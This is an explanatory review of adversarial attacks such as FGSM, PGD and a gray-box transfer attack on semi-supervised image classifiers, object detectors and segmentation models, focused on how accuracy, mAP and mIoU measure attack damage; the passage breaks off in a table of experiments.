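# Adversarial attacks on semi-supervised image classification, object detection and semantic segmentation: how vulnerability varies across vision tasks

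## Semi-supervised vision models and how they are attacked

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small labelled set together with a larger unlabelled set. It is attractive in computer vision mostly because careful annotations cost much more than photographs. Yang, Zhao and Zhao (2024) report in *UniMatch V2* that labelling a single street scene from the Cityscapes dataset takes around an hour and a half. Researchers have developed semi-supervised methods for image classification, object detection and semantic segmentation. Like other neural networks, the resulting models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which small, deliberately chosen changes to an image, often too slight for a person to see, can make the model's output wrong.

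### What the models output

An image classifier gives one label to the whole picture. It computes a probability for each class and predicts the most probable class. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of very small photographs in ten classes, the output is ten probabilities.

An object detector returns a list of boxes, and the length of the list varies with the image. Each box has a position, a size, a class such as "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To produce the list, the detector generates thousands of candidate boxes, then discards those that overlap a higher-scoring box (non-maximum suppression) and those with low scores.

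A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. A Cityscapes image measures 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so the model outputs about 2.1 million labels, each chosen from 19 classes.

Networks for these tasks usually consist of a backbone and a task-specific head. The backbone turns the image into features, which are arrays of numbers that encode its edges, textures and shapes. The head turns the features into a label for the image, a list of boxes or a label for each pixel.

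### FixMatch

Most current semi-supervised methods use pseudo-labelling, consistency training or both. A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction on an unlabelled image, which training then treats as the true label. Consistency training teaches the model to give the same output for differently altered versions of one image. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combined the two for image classification, and detection and segmentation methods later adopted its approach. In its main experiments, each training step used 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images and went as follows.

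1. The model predicts the labelled images, and the program computes the cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the true class receives a low probability.
2. The program makes a weakly altered copy of each unlabelled image. It shifts the picture by up to 12.5% in each direction and, half of the time, flips it left to right. The model predicts class probabilities q for this copy.
3. If the largest probability in q reaches a threshold τ of 0.95, the corresponding class becomes the pseudo-label. A prediction of "cat" at 0.97 passes. At 0.80 it fails, and the image adds nothing to the loss in this step.
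4. The program makes a strongly altered copy of the same image, with a random series of heavy distortions and a blanked-out patch. The model predicts this copy too, and the program compares the prediction with the pseudo-label.
5. The model's weights change so as to lower the sum of the labelled and the unlabelled loss.

In symbols, the loss on a batch of N unlabelled images u is

ℓ = (1/N) · Σ 1[max(q) ≥ τ] · H(q̂, p(A(u)))

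where q̂ is the pseudo-label, A(u) the strongly altered image, p the model's prediction and H the cross-entropy. The bracket equals 1 when the prediction on the weak copy passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Early in training few predictions pass, so the model learns mainly from human labels, and the unlabelled images come in as its confidence grows.

Combining pseudo-labelling with consistency training, as FixMatch does, greatly reduces error. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, a label ratio (the share of training images that carry labels) of 0.5%, Sohn and colleagues measured error rates of 49.8% for pseudo-labelling alone, 54.3% for a simple form of consistency training and 5.1% for FixMatch. However, a wrong pseudo-label can still pass the threshold if the model is confident in it. It then becomes a training target and makes the model more confident in its error, a failure known as confirmation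 bias.

### When the pseudo-labels are boxes

A detector's pseudo-label is a set of boxes, which can be wrong in more ways than a single class label. An object may be missing, a box may contain no object, the class may be wrong, or the box's edges may be misplaced.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Teacher for Semi-Supervised Object Detection*, divided the work between two copies of one detector. They train the detector on the labelled images alone and then duplicate it. One copy, the teacher, receives the weakly altered image and supplies pseudo-boxes. The other, the student, receives the strongly altered image and learns from those boxes. Training updates only the student directly, and the teacher follows as a moving average of the student's weights:

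θ(teacher) ← α · θ(teacher) + (1 − α) · θ(student)

With α close to 1 the teacher changes slowly, and a bad batch does little damage to the next round of pseudo-labels.

The confidence threshold helps less in object detection than in classification, because a box's score rates its class and not its location. Liu and colleagues therefore use pseudo-boxes to train only the student's classification parts, and train it to locate objects using only the labelled images. Class imbalance is another problem. Background makes up about 70% of a detector's training instances, and people make up about 30% of the objects in COCO, the usual detection dataset. A detector trained with few labels is biased towards these frequent classes, and its pseudo-labels pass the bias on to the student. Liu and colleagues counter this with a loss that gives more weight to instances on which the model has low confidence.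 With 1% of COCO labelled, the full method raised mean average precision (mAP, the usual score for object detection) from 9.05 to 20.75.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Semi-Supervised Object Detection with Soft Teacher*, measured the effect of a strict threshold on 10,000 images whose true boxes were known. At a threshold of 0.9, which produced their best detector, 89% of the remaining boxes were correct, but they covered only 33% of the objects. A student that treated these labels as complete would learn to classify most objects as background. Soft Teacher therefore weights the loss for each candidate box that counts as background by how strongly the teacher also rates it as background. To select boxes for position training, the method nudges each candidate several times, has the teacher correct each nudged version, and keeps the box only if the corrections agree.

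Since then, detectors have changed more than the training method. Shehzadi, Ifza and colleagues (2024) reviewed 27 methods in *Semi-Supervised Object Detection*, from convolutional networks to transformers, and still sorted the field mainly into pseudo-labelling and consistency training. *Oriented Semi-DETR for Semi-Supervised Aerial Object Detection* (2026) describes a transformer detector with the familiar parts: a moving-average teacher on the weak view, a score threshold and a student on the strong view. It adds a statistical test that splits the pseudo-boxes into reliable and unreliable ones.

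### When the pseudo-labels are pixel masks

FixMatch adapts more easily to segmentation, because the model predicts class probabilities for every pixel. The most probable class becomes the pixel's pseudo-label, and only pixels whose highest probability reaches the threshold count in the loss. Segmentation models are least certain at the edges of objects, so one image can supply pseudo-labels for the middle of a road but none along the kerb.

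Yang, Qi and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Consistency in Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* that applying FixMatch directly to segmentation beat almost all the specialised methods of the time, provided that the strong alterations were strong enough. With 92 labelled images from the Pascal VOC dataset, the model reached a mean intersection over union (mIoU, the usual score for segmentation) of 39.5 without strong alterations and 63.9 with colour changes and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Their own method, UniMatch, makes two strongly altered copies instead of one. A third branch uses the weakly altered image and switches off a random half of the feature channels. All three predictions must match the mask predicted from the weakly altered image with all its channels. UniMatch V2 merges these branches into two, gives each the half of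 the channels that the other lacks, and takes its pseudo-labels from a moving-average teacher.

(The 92 images are a "1/16" split in this literature, which counts them against Pascal's 1,464 carefully annotated images. Against all 10,582 training images the label ratio is 0.9%.)

The confidence threshold filters out fewer pixels with newer backbones. *CW-BASS v2* (Tarubinga, 2026) compared two teachers on Pascal VOC. A partly trained teacher with a ResNet-50 backbone, the older standard, gave 53% of pixels a confidence above 0.95. A teacher built on DINOv2, a large pretrained backbone, gave 98% of pixels a confidence above 0.95. The DINOv2 teacher's confident pixels were mostly correct on Pascal VOC, so a fixed strict threshold still worked best. On ADE20K, a harder dataset with 150 classes, only about 89% of its confident pixels were correct.

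### Semi-supervised learning and self-supervised pretraining

DINOv2 also learned from unlabelled images, but through self-supervised pretraining, which trains a network without any labels before it is adapted to a task. Semi-supervised learning starts with a task and labels for some of the images, and uses the unlabelled images to help the model learn that task. Papers abbreviate both methods as "SSL", and one model can use both.

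UniMatch V2 is such a model, and its published comparisons show roughly how much each component contributes. With a ResNet-101 backbone, training on only the 92 labelled Pascal images gave an mIoU of 45.1, and the original UniMatch raised it to 75.2. With the DINOv2-Base backbone, the same labelled images alone gave 76.9, and UniMatch V2 raised that to 86.3. Changing the backbone therefore improved the labels-only result by about as much as semi-supervised training had with ResNet-101, though the DINOv2 model is also larger, so pretraining may not account for the whole gain.

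When a classifier starts from a strong pretrained backbone, unlabelled images can add very little. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) used FixMatch and three related methods to train models initialised from DINOv2 and from CLIP, a backbone pretrained on captioned images. Across six datasets, fine-tuning on the few labelled images alone often matched these methods. Unlabelled images have remained more useful in segmentation. In Yang and colleagues' UniMatch V2 experiments with DINOv2-Base, they added 9.4 points with 92 labelled images and 2.5 points with 1,464. A semi-supervised model's robustness or vulnerability to an attack may therefore come from its backbone rather than its semi-supervised training, and separating the two requires comparing models with the same backbone.

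### Adversarial examples, FGSM and PGD

Training lowers a model's loss by changing its weights. An attacker keeps the weights as they are and raises the loss by changing the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a maximisation:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the model's weights, L the loss and δ the perturbation. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel value. Image files usually store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and models usually rescale these to between 0 and 1, so one step is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by up to eight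 steps.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the whole budget at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel value, whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss. FGSM changes every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, regardless of the gradient's size.

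A toy classifier with four pixel values shows the arithmetic. Its input is x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.70, 0.40), its weights are w = (4, −3, 2, −5) and its offset is −0.6. The score is w·x − 0.6 = 0.2, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 0.55 for the true class, so the classifier is right. The loss rises as the score falls, so the signs of its gradient, (−, +, −, +), are opposite to those of the weights. Moving each pixel by ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, in the direction of its gradient sign gives the new image (0.469, 0.231, 0.669, 0.431). Each value changes by only about 3% of the full range, but the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.031 × 14 ≈ 0.44, to −0.24. The probability of the true class drops to 0.44 and the prediction flips.

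For a linear model like this one, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that, for a fixed ε, the shift in the score grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, compared with four in this example.

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

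xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The step size is α, and Π moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, five steps in the same direction would change a pixel value by 10/255, but the projection limits the change to 8/255. Attackers commonly start from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD.

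The strong alterations in FixMatch are much larger than 8/255, but they are random, so they prepare a model poorly for an attack. The effects of random noise on a weighted sum tend to cancel, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, whereas the changes in FGSM all push the sum in the same direction. Adversarial training instead trains a model on attacked images so that it resists them. The maximisation needs a label y, so for unlabelled images *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (Ye, Kannan and Prasanna, 2024) uses a pseudo-label.

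### What the attacker knows and when the attack happens

FGSM and PGD use gradients, which can only be computed with access to a model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the architecture and the training data. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption gives a worst-case test. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. By this definition, an attacker who has the weights but not the training data is also gray-box, although FGSM and PGD would work just as well.

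An attacker without the target's weights can train a surrogate model and run PGD on it. The resulting adversarial examples may transfer to the target, because models with different architectures and training sets often misclassify the same examples.

These attacks happen at test time, after training has ended. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the training data so that the trained model makes errors. Semi-supervised learning is an attractive target for poisoning because no annotator has to look at the unlabelled images.

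### One budget, three tasks

The FGSM and PGD formulas work for all three tasks, but each task uses a different loss. A classifier has one cross-entropy term per image. The detector of Liu and colleagues has four terms, one for class and one for position at both the candidate stage and the final stage. A segmentation model averages cross-entropy over every pixel. With ε = 8/255, the limit on the change to each pixel is the same whether an attacker has to overturn one decision in classification or two million in segmentation.

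Training with few labels could make a model either more or less vulnerable to attack. A student model that has learned its teacher's errors may fail under a small perturbation, while one trained on heavily distorted images may withstand larger perturbations than an ordinary model. Does the same perturbation budget do the same harm in classification, detection and segmentation, and does training with few labels change the answer?

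## What accuracy, mAP and mIoU reveal about an attack

Researchers usually measure an attack's harm by comparing a model's scores on clean and attacked images. The standard score is accuracy for classification, mAP for detection and mIoU for segmentation. These scores measure different things, so equal drops in two of them don't necessarily mean equal harm.

### Accuracy and pixel accuracy

Accuracy is the share of images to which a classifier gives the right label:

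accuracy = (correctly labelled images) / (all images)

Accuracy counts each image as 1 if the predicted class is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In the four-pixel example above, a small fall in the probability of the true class was enough to change the prediction. If the probability had fallen from 0.99 to 0.51, accuracy would have stayed the same, even though the attack had changed the output more. All errors also lower accuracy equally, whether a cat is labelled as a dog or as a truck.

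Many papers report an attack success rate, which *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, defines as the percentage of adversarial examples that cause misclassification. The rate depends on which images the attacker starts from. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and only 40 after an attack. The success rate is 60% over all 100 images, but the classifier got 20 of those 60 wrong before the attack. Over the 80 images it had right, the rate is 50%, because the attack flipped 40 of them.

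A segmentation model can earn partial credit on an image. Its pixel accuracy is

pixel accuracy = (correctly labelled pixels) / (all pixels with a true label)

If a segmentation model labels every pixel of an image correctly and an attack makes 60% of those labels wrong, the pixel accuracy is still 0.4. A classifier makes only one prediction per image, so its accuracy on an image falls to 0 if the attack succeeds. Over a whole dataset, a pixel accuracy of 40% could mean that the attack changed 60% of the labels in every image, or that it changed all the labels in six images out of ten and none in the rest. A classification accuracy of 40% can only mean that six images out of ten were misclassified.

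It is therefore less clear when an attack on a segmentation model has succeeded. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, use the attack pixel success rate (APSR):

APSR = (labelled pixels that are wrong under attack) / (all labelled pixels)

In semantic segmentation, an attack's pixel success rate is one minus the pixel accuracy under attack. Rony et al. call an attack successful if this rate reaches 99%, and acknowledge that any threshold is arbitrary. By this standard, an attack that makes the model misclassify 60% of the pixels fails, although the resulting map would be useless for driving.

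*SegPAR* (2026), a black-box attack that alters only a small number of pixels, instead maximises the share of pixels whose predicted label differs from the model's prediction on the clean image. The attacker therefore needs no true labels, but the share also includes any pixels that the attack happens to correct.

### Mean intersection over union

For a class c, intersection over union (IoU) compares the area the model labels as c with the area that really is c:

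IoU(c) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

mIoU = (1/C) · Σ IoU(c), summed over the C classes

True positives (TP) are pixels of class c that the model labels as c. False positives (FP) are pixels it wrongly labels as c, and false negatives (FN) are pixels of class c that it labels as something else. The usual version of mIoU adds up these counts over the whole dataset before dividing.

A misclassified pixel can lower the IoU of two classes, because it is a false negative for its true class and a false positive for the predicted one. Suppose an image is half road and half grass, and an attack makes the model label 60% of each class as the other. For each class, true positives then cover 20% of the image, false negatives 30% and false positives 30%, so the IoU is 20/80. The pixel accuracy is 0.40, but the mIoU is 0.25.

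Large objects dominate the pooled score. Suppose birds cover 10,000 pixels in one image and 100 pixels in each of nine others, and the model labels every pixel correctly. An attack then makes the model label the nine small birds as background. The pooled IoU for birds is now 10,000 / 10,900, or 0.92, while averaging the IoUs of the ten images gives (1 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 0.1. If the model instead mislabels only the large bird as background, the pooled IoU is 0.08 and the image-wise average is 0.9.

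Pixel accuracy barely changes under either attack. If each image has 100,000 pixels, erasing the nine small birds lowers it from 100% to 99.91%, and erasing the large bird lowers it to 99%.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, write the image-wise score over N images as

image-wise mIoU = (1/(N·C)) · Σₙ Σ_c TP(c,n) / (TP(c,n) + FP(c,n) + FN(c,n))

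and recommend reporting it beside the pooled score, because attacks often remove small objects while large ones survive. An experiment in *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) shows the same bias without an attack. As a predicted region gradually grew to cover a large object, mIoU rose steeply. For small objects it barely moved.

Most images contain only a few of a dataset's classes, so an image-wise score also needs a rule for absent ones. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman et al., 2023) skips a class in any image where it does not occur, even if the model predicts it there. If an attack makes a model predict a pedestrian on an empty road, the pooled IoU for "person" falls but the image-wise IoU does not. Among the image-wise scores, the error lowers only the IoU for "road", which has lost those pixels.

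Rony and colleagues object that mIoU favours small regions, and Wang and colleagues that it favours large objects. Both are right, because averaging over classes gives a rare class such as "traffic light" as much weight as "road", but within each class large objects supply most of the pixels.

An attack also cannot lower the score on images where a network already scores 0. Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks and scored them on clean images. On the Pascal Context dataset, the networks' image-wise scores ranged from 46% to 60%, but every network scored 0 on the worst 1% of images for each class.

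Finally, mIoU uses only the highest-scoring class at each pixel, so it doesn't detect poorly calibrated confidence. In *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy*, Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich (2025) found this problem in semi-supervised models.

### Mean average precision

*One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard way to match a detector's boxes to real objects, which is the first step in scoring it. A box can match an object of its class if their IoU, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, reaches a threshold such as 0.5. If several boxes qualify for the same object, only the one with the highest confidence score matches it. All unmatched boxes are false positives.

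The evaluator then goes down the list of boxes from the highest score to the lowest and computes two numbers at each step:

precision = (true boxes so far) / (all boxes so far)

recall = (true boxes so far) / (all real objects)

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean of AP over the classes. Because the raw curve is jagged, the usual interpolation rule replaces the precision at each recall level r with the highest precision at that level or any higher one:

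p̂(r) = max p(r′) over all r′ ≥ r

AP = ∫ p̂(r) dr, from r = 0 to r = 1

In this example, a detector finds all three objects of one class in an image, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The table shows how different attacks affect its AP.

| Result of the attack | Raw precision at each true box | AP |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| The object scored 0.7 vanishes | 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| A false box scored 0.95 appears | 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.75 |
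| A hundred false boxes scored 0.1 appear | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |

When an object vanishes, recall never exceeds 2/3, so precision counts as zero over the last third of the curve. The false box ranks first because its confidence is 0.95, so precision starts at 0 and rises to 3/4 by the last true box. Interpolation then raises the whole curve to 3/4. Without it, the average of the three precisions would be 0.64, and the false box would lower the score more than the lost object does.

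Datasets also differ in how they approximate the area. COCO averages the precision at 101 evenly spaced recall levels, which gives 0.66 in the vanished-object example. The older Pascal VOC 2007 rule, set out in *Two-phase weakly supervised object detection with pseudo ground truth mining* (2021), uses 11 levels and gives 0.64.

The hundred low-scoring boxes don't lower AP because they come after recall has reached 1. *Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect in instance segmentation, where a model outlines each object separately. A more lenient method of removing duplicates added 286 false detections and five true ones without lowering AP. If the hundred false boxes scored 0.95 instead of 0.1, however, AP would fall to 3/103, or about 0.03. Under COCO's limit of 100 detections per image, it would fall to 0 because the false boxes would fill all 100 places.

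AP depends on the order of the scores, not their size, as *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out. If an attack divides every score in the dataset by ten, AP does not change, but a detector set to show only boxes that score above 0.25 would show none.

The measured effect of an attack also depends on the IoU threshold. Suppose a 100 by 100 pixel box fits its object exactly, and an attack moves it 20 pixels to the right. The overlap is 8,000 pixels and the combined area is 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The box still counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5. COCO, however, averages AP over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and this box passes only the lowest four. If an attack moved every box in the dataset this way, an otherwise perfect detector would keep an AP of 1 at the 0.5 threshold but drop to 0.4 on COCO's average. The boxes would still pass the 0.5 threshold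 after a shift of 33 pixels, but at 34 they would fail and both scores would be 0.

Papers use "mAP" both for a score at a single threshold and for the average over several thresholds. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for the average and AP@0.5 for a single threshold.

A fall in mAP can overstate the practical damage from an attack. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes an object covered by several overlapping boxes, none of which reaches an IoU of 0.5. The evaluation counts the object as missed, although the detector did place boxes on it.

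mAP also does not show how a detector fails. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) ran the same ten-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255 on several detectors. YOLOv3-tiny, a conventional network, lost 95.9% of its mAP and 99.6% of its boxes. EMS-YOLO, a spiking network whose units communicate in binary pulses, lost 92.0% of its mAP, from 0.528 to 0.042, but only 29.0% of its boxes. Most of the remaining boxes were wrong. A monitor that counted boxes would flag YOLOv3-tiny's failure much more readily than EMS-YOLO's. EMS-YOLO's pattern seems to be rare, since the other three spiking detectors lost most of their boxes and EMS-YOLO lost 89.0% under a stronger attack.

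### Absolute and relative drops

The absolute drop is the clean score minus the attacked score. The relative drop divides this by the clean score:

relative drop = (clean score − attacked score) / clean score

Suppose an attack lowers a detector from 20 to 10 mAP (usually reported multiplied by 100) and a classifier from 95% to 47.5% accuracy. The absolute drops are 10 and 47.5 points, but both relative drops are 50%. By the absolute drops, the classifier looks almost five times as fragile, mainly because the detector had only 20 points to lose. Such gaps between clean scores are normal in semi-supervised learning, as the results of FixMatch and of Liu and colleagues' detector show.

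The relative drop corrects for the different starting points, but a 50% drop still does not mean the same in both tasks. For the classifier, it means that the attack flipped half of the images that had been right, provided it corrected none of the others. A detector can lose half its mAP in several ways. For a detector that starts with a perfect score, each of these would do it:

- Half of the objects vanish.
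- The detector still finds every object, but an equal number of false boxes outrank all the true ones, so precision is 1/2 at full recall.
- The detector finds every object and adds no false boxes, but each box, 100 pixels wide, moves 15 pixels sideways. The IoU falls to 0.74, which passes five of COCO's ten thresholds.

Only the vanishing attack makes the detector miss objects at the 0.5 threshold. A car's planning software might still work if boxes are 15 pixels off, but not if the detector misses half the pedestrians.

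The relative drop can also mislead when two models for the same task start from different scores. Liu and colleagues' detector reached 9.05 mAP without unlabelled images and 20.75 with them. If an attack reduced these scores to 5 and 8 mAP, the semi-supervised detector would still be the better of the two. But it would seem more fragile, because its relative drop would be 61%, compared with 45% for the other model.

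Nguyen and colleagues suggest using effective robustness, a measure designed for classifiers facing natural changes in their images. It measures how far a model lies above or below a curve that predicts attacked scores from clean scores. This would separate unusual robustness from plain accuracy, but fitting the curve requires many models.

If an attack reduces every model's score to almost zero, no way of computing the drop can show which models are more robust. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a pair of benchmarks covering 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, ranks models by the mIoU or mAP that remains under attack. At ε = 8/255, almost all the segmentation models failed completely, so their relative drops would all be close to 100%, and results at that budget could not show how robustness relates to clean performance.

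### Budgets and lost objects

Instead of fixing the budget and measuring the damage, an evaluator can fix the damage and measure the budget. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, define a robustness radius for any score and any target, including a fall to half the clean value. Applied to a whole dataset, this gives

ε½ = the smallest ε at which an attack can reduce the score to half its clean value

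Some invented figures show why this can be more informative:

| Budget ε | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, accuracy (%) | 95 | 70 | 40 | 5 |
| Detector, mAP | 20 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Linear interpolation between the measured points puts ε½ at 1.75/255 for the classifier and 0.83/255 for the detector, so the detector loses half its score at about half the budget that halves the classifier's. This difference is hard to see at 4/255, where the relative drops are 95% and 100% and the two models seem about equally fragile.

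Theperturbation budget measured for a model depends on the strength of the attack used to find it. On one Cityscapes model, Rony and colleagues needed a median perturbation of 6.30/255 to flip 99% of the pixels with DAG, an older attack, but only 0.24/255 with their own. The true minimum may be lower still. Massena and colleagues can also compute a lower bound on this minimum, but they do so for networks built to limit how fast the output can change. If a comparison uses a strong attack in one task and a weak one in another, the result may therefore reflect differences between the attacks more than differences between the tasks.

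The choice of average also matters. With another attack, FMN, the median perturbation on the same Cityscapes model was 1.97/255, but the mean was 96.57/255 because Rony and colleagues recorded every failed attempt as 255/255.

Halving mAP is still not the same event as halving accuracy, however. To compare tasks in a common unit, an evaluator can count objects:

share of objects lost = (objects found before the attack but not after it) / (objects found before the attack)

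For a classifier with one object per image, the share of objects lost is the proportion of correctly labelled images that the attack causes it to mislabel. A detector finds an object if one of its boxes has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5. Segmentation can use the same threshold on datasets that mark individual objects. Wang and colleagues compute an approximate IoU for each object by dividing the false-positive pixels among the objects of a class in proportion to their size. In the bird example, the attack on the small birds removes nine out of ten objects, but the pooled IoU is still 0.92.

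*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) applies a similar rule to attacks that use a printed patch to stop vision-language models, which take images and text as input, from locating a target in a photograph. A failure counts only if the model finds the target when a plain grey patch replaces the adversarial one. This excludes failures that would happen without the attack or that occur only because the patch covers part of the image. The framework then sorts failures by whether the model gives no valid box, draws its box around the patch or draws it elsewhere.

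A drawback of this rule is that each model is tested on different images. Even without a patch, one model found only 27.6% of the pedestrians in a set of street scenes, so its failure rate covers a small and probably easy selection of them. Models trained with few labels raise the same problem. The comparison would be fairer if it included only objects that all the models find in clean images.

The share of objects lost also leaves out false detections. An attack that adds a phantom pedestrian to every image but hides no real objects would score zero on this measure. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a study of patch attacks on radar images, therefore reports missed objects and false detections alongside mAP. Under its strongest attack, the detector missed 41% of the objects and produced about one false box per image.

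## One attack tested on semi-supervised models in all three tasks

Very few researchers have attacked semi-supervised models in more than one vision task. Jo, Kim and Suh (2024), in *Exploring Public Data Vulnerabilities in Semi-Supervised Learning Models through Gray-box Adversarial Attack*, ran the same kind of attack against classifiers, detectors and segmentation models. According to the paper's text, the classifiers lost 68% to 98% of their accuracy, the detectors 50% to 91% of their mAP and the segmentation models 39% to 66% of their mIoU. The classification range comes from one old method. Using that range, classification is the most vulnerable task and segmentation the least, but under PGD, four newer classifiers in the same paper lost a smaller share of their score than any of the segmentation models.

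### How the attack works

People who build semi-supervised models often take their labelled images from a public dataset and add unlabelled images of their own. The gray-box attack of Jo and colleagues relies on the attacker being able to download the same labelled images.

1. The developer trains an auxiliary model on the public labelled images, uses it to pseudo-label the unlabelled images, and trains the target model on both sets.
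2. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the labelled images alone, with ordinary supervised learning.
3. The attacker takes a test image and runs FGSM, PGD or a similar attack on the surrogate.
4. The attacker submits the altered image to the target.

The attacker does not need the target model's weights or its unlabelled images, and does not send it trial queries. The attack does not change the training data, so it is not poisoning.

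Besides FGSM and PGD with 10 or 100 steps, Jo and colleagues used two close relatives. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random starting point. The momentum method, MI-FGSM, replaces the gradient at each step with a running total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The factor μ sets how much of the earlier direction carries over. The running total steadies the attack's direction, so the attack depends less on the details of the surrogate and is more likely to transfer to other models.

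### Gradient alignment

The attacker moves the image along the surrogate's gradient, but the harm depends on the target's gradient. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how the two are related. They treated the target's loss ℓ as a straight line near the image and limited the perturbation to a total (Euclidean) length ε. The attacker's best perturbation then points along the gradient of the surrogate's loss ℓ̂, and the target's loss rises by about

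Δℓ = ε · ‖∇ₓℓ‖ · R

R = (∇ₓℓ̂ · ∇ₓℓ) / (‖∇ₓℓ̂‖ · ‖∇ₓℓ‖)

R, the gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. It equals 1 in a white-box attack, where surrogate and target are the same model, and 0 if the gradients are at right angles. R is therefore the fraction of the white-box damage that an attack using the surrogate can do.

The four-pixel classifier used earlier to explain FGSM can serve as a target. Its weights are (4, −3, 2, −5), its score is 0.2, and a white-box attack with ε = 8/255 on each pixel value lowers the score by 0.44. Suppose the surrogate's weights are (4, −3, −2, −5), with the wrong sign for the third pixel. FGSM then moves that pixel in the wrong direction, and the target's score falls by 0.031 × (4 + 3 − 2 + 5) ≈ 0.31. The new score is −0.11, so the prediction still flips. If the surrogate also has the wrong sign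 for the second pixel, the score falls by only 0.031 × (4 − 3 − 2 + 5) ≈ 0.13, and the target's prediction stays correct. R is 0.85 with one wrong sign and 0.52 with two.

Alignment is one of three factors that Demontis and colleagues identified. The second is the size of the target's gradient, ‖∇ₓℓ‖, which determines how much damage an attack could do even with a perfect surrogate. The third is how much the surrogate's loss changes when the attacker retrains it on a fresh sample of images. If it changes a lot, the attack exploits peculiarities of one training set that the target may not share. In their experiments, attacks built on strongly regularised surrogates transferred better because these surrogates learn smoother functions, whose loss varies less between training sets.

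Jo and colleagues argue that shared labelled data should improve alignment between the surrogate and target models, because both then learn the same task from the same kind of images. Semi-supervised training might strengthen this effect, because the target also learns from the pseudo-labels of a model trained on the shared images, and a surrogate trained on those images may make similar mistakes.

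They tested the argument on a small scale, training the same architecture, WideResNet-28-8, as both surrogate and target on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and computing the cosine similarity of the gradients for each pairing. The gradients were noticeably less aligned when the two networks were trained on different datasets, which is unsurprising when one has learned house numbers and the other animals and vehicles. The attack depends on a narrower claim, that an attacker gains from having the images the target was trained on. Testing that claim would mean comparing a surrogate trained on those images with one trained on other images from the same dataset.

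Demontis and colleagues had already trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines, using 5,900 images for each target and 5,900 different ones for each surrogate. Attacks still transferred, and those from strongly regularised surrogates did about as much damage when the surrogates were trained on only 20% of their images as with all of them. The attacker therefore didn't need the target's own training images, at least for small classifiers and an easy task. If the same holds for larger networks, keeping the labelled images secret would offer little protection against an attacker who can collect and label similar ones.

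### The experiments in each task

| | Classification | Detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10, SVHN | COCO | Pascal VOC 2012 |
| Labelled images | 10,000, 4,000 and 1,000 | 1% and 5% | 1% and 5% |
| Target methods | Pseudo-Label, FixMatch, FlexMatch, ReMixMatch, SimMatch | Unbiased Teacher, Soft Teacher, PseCo | ReCo, CutMix, CutOut |
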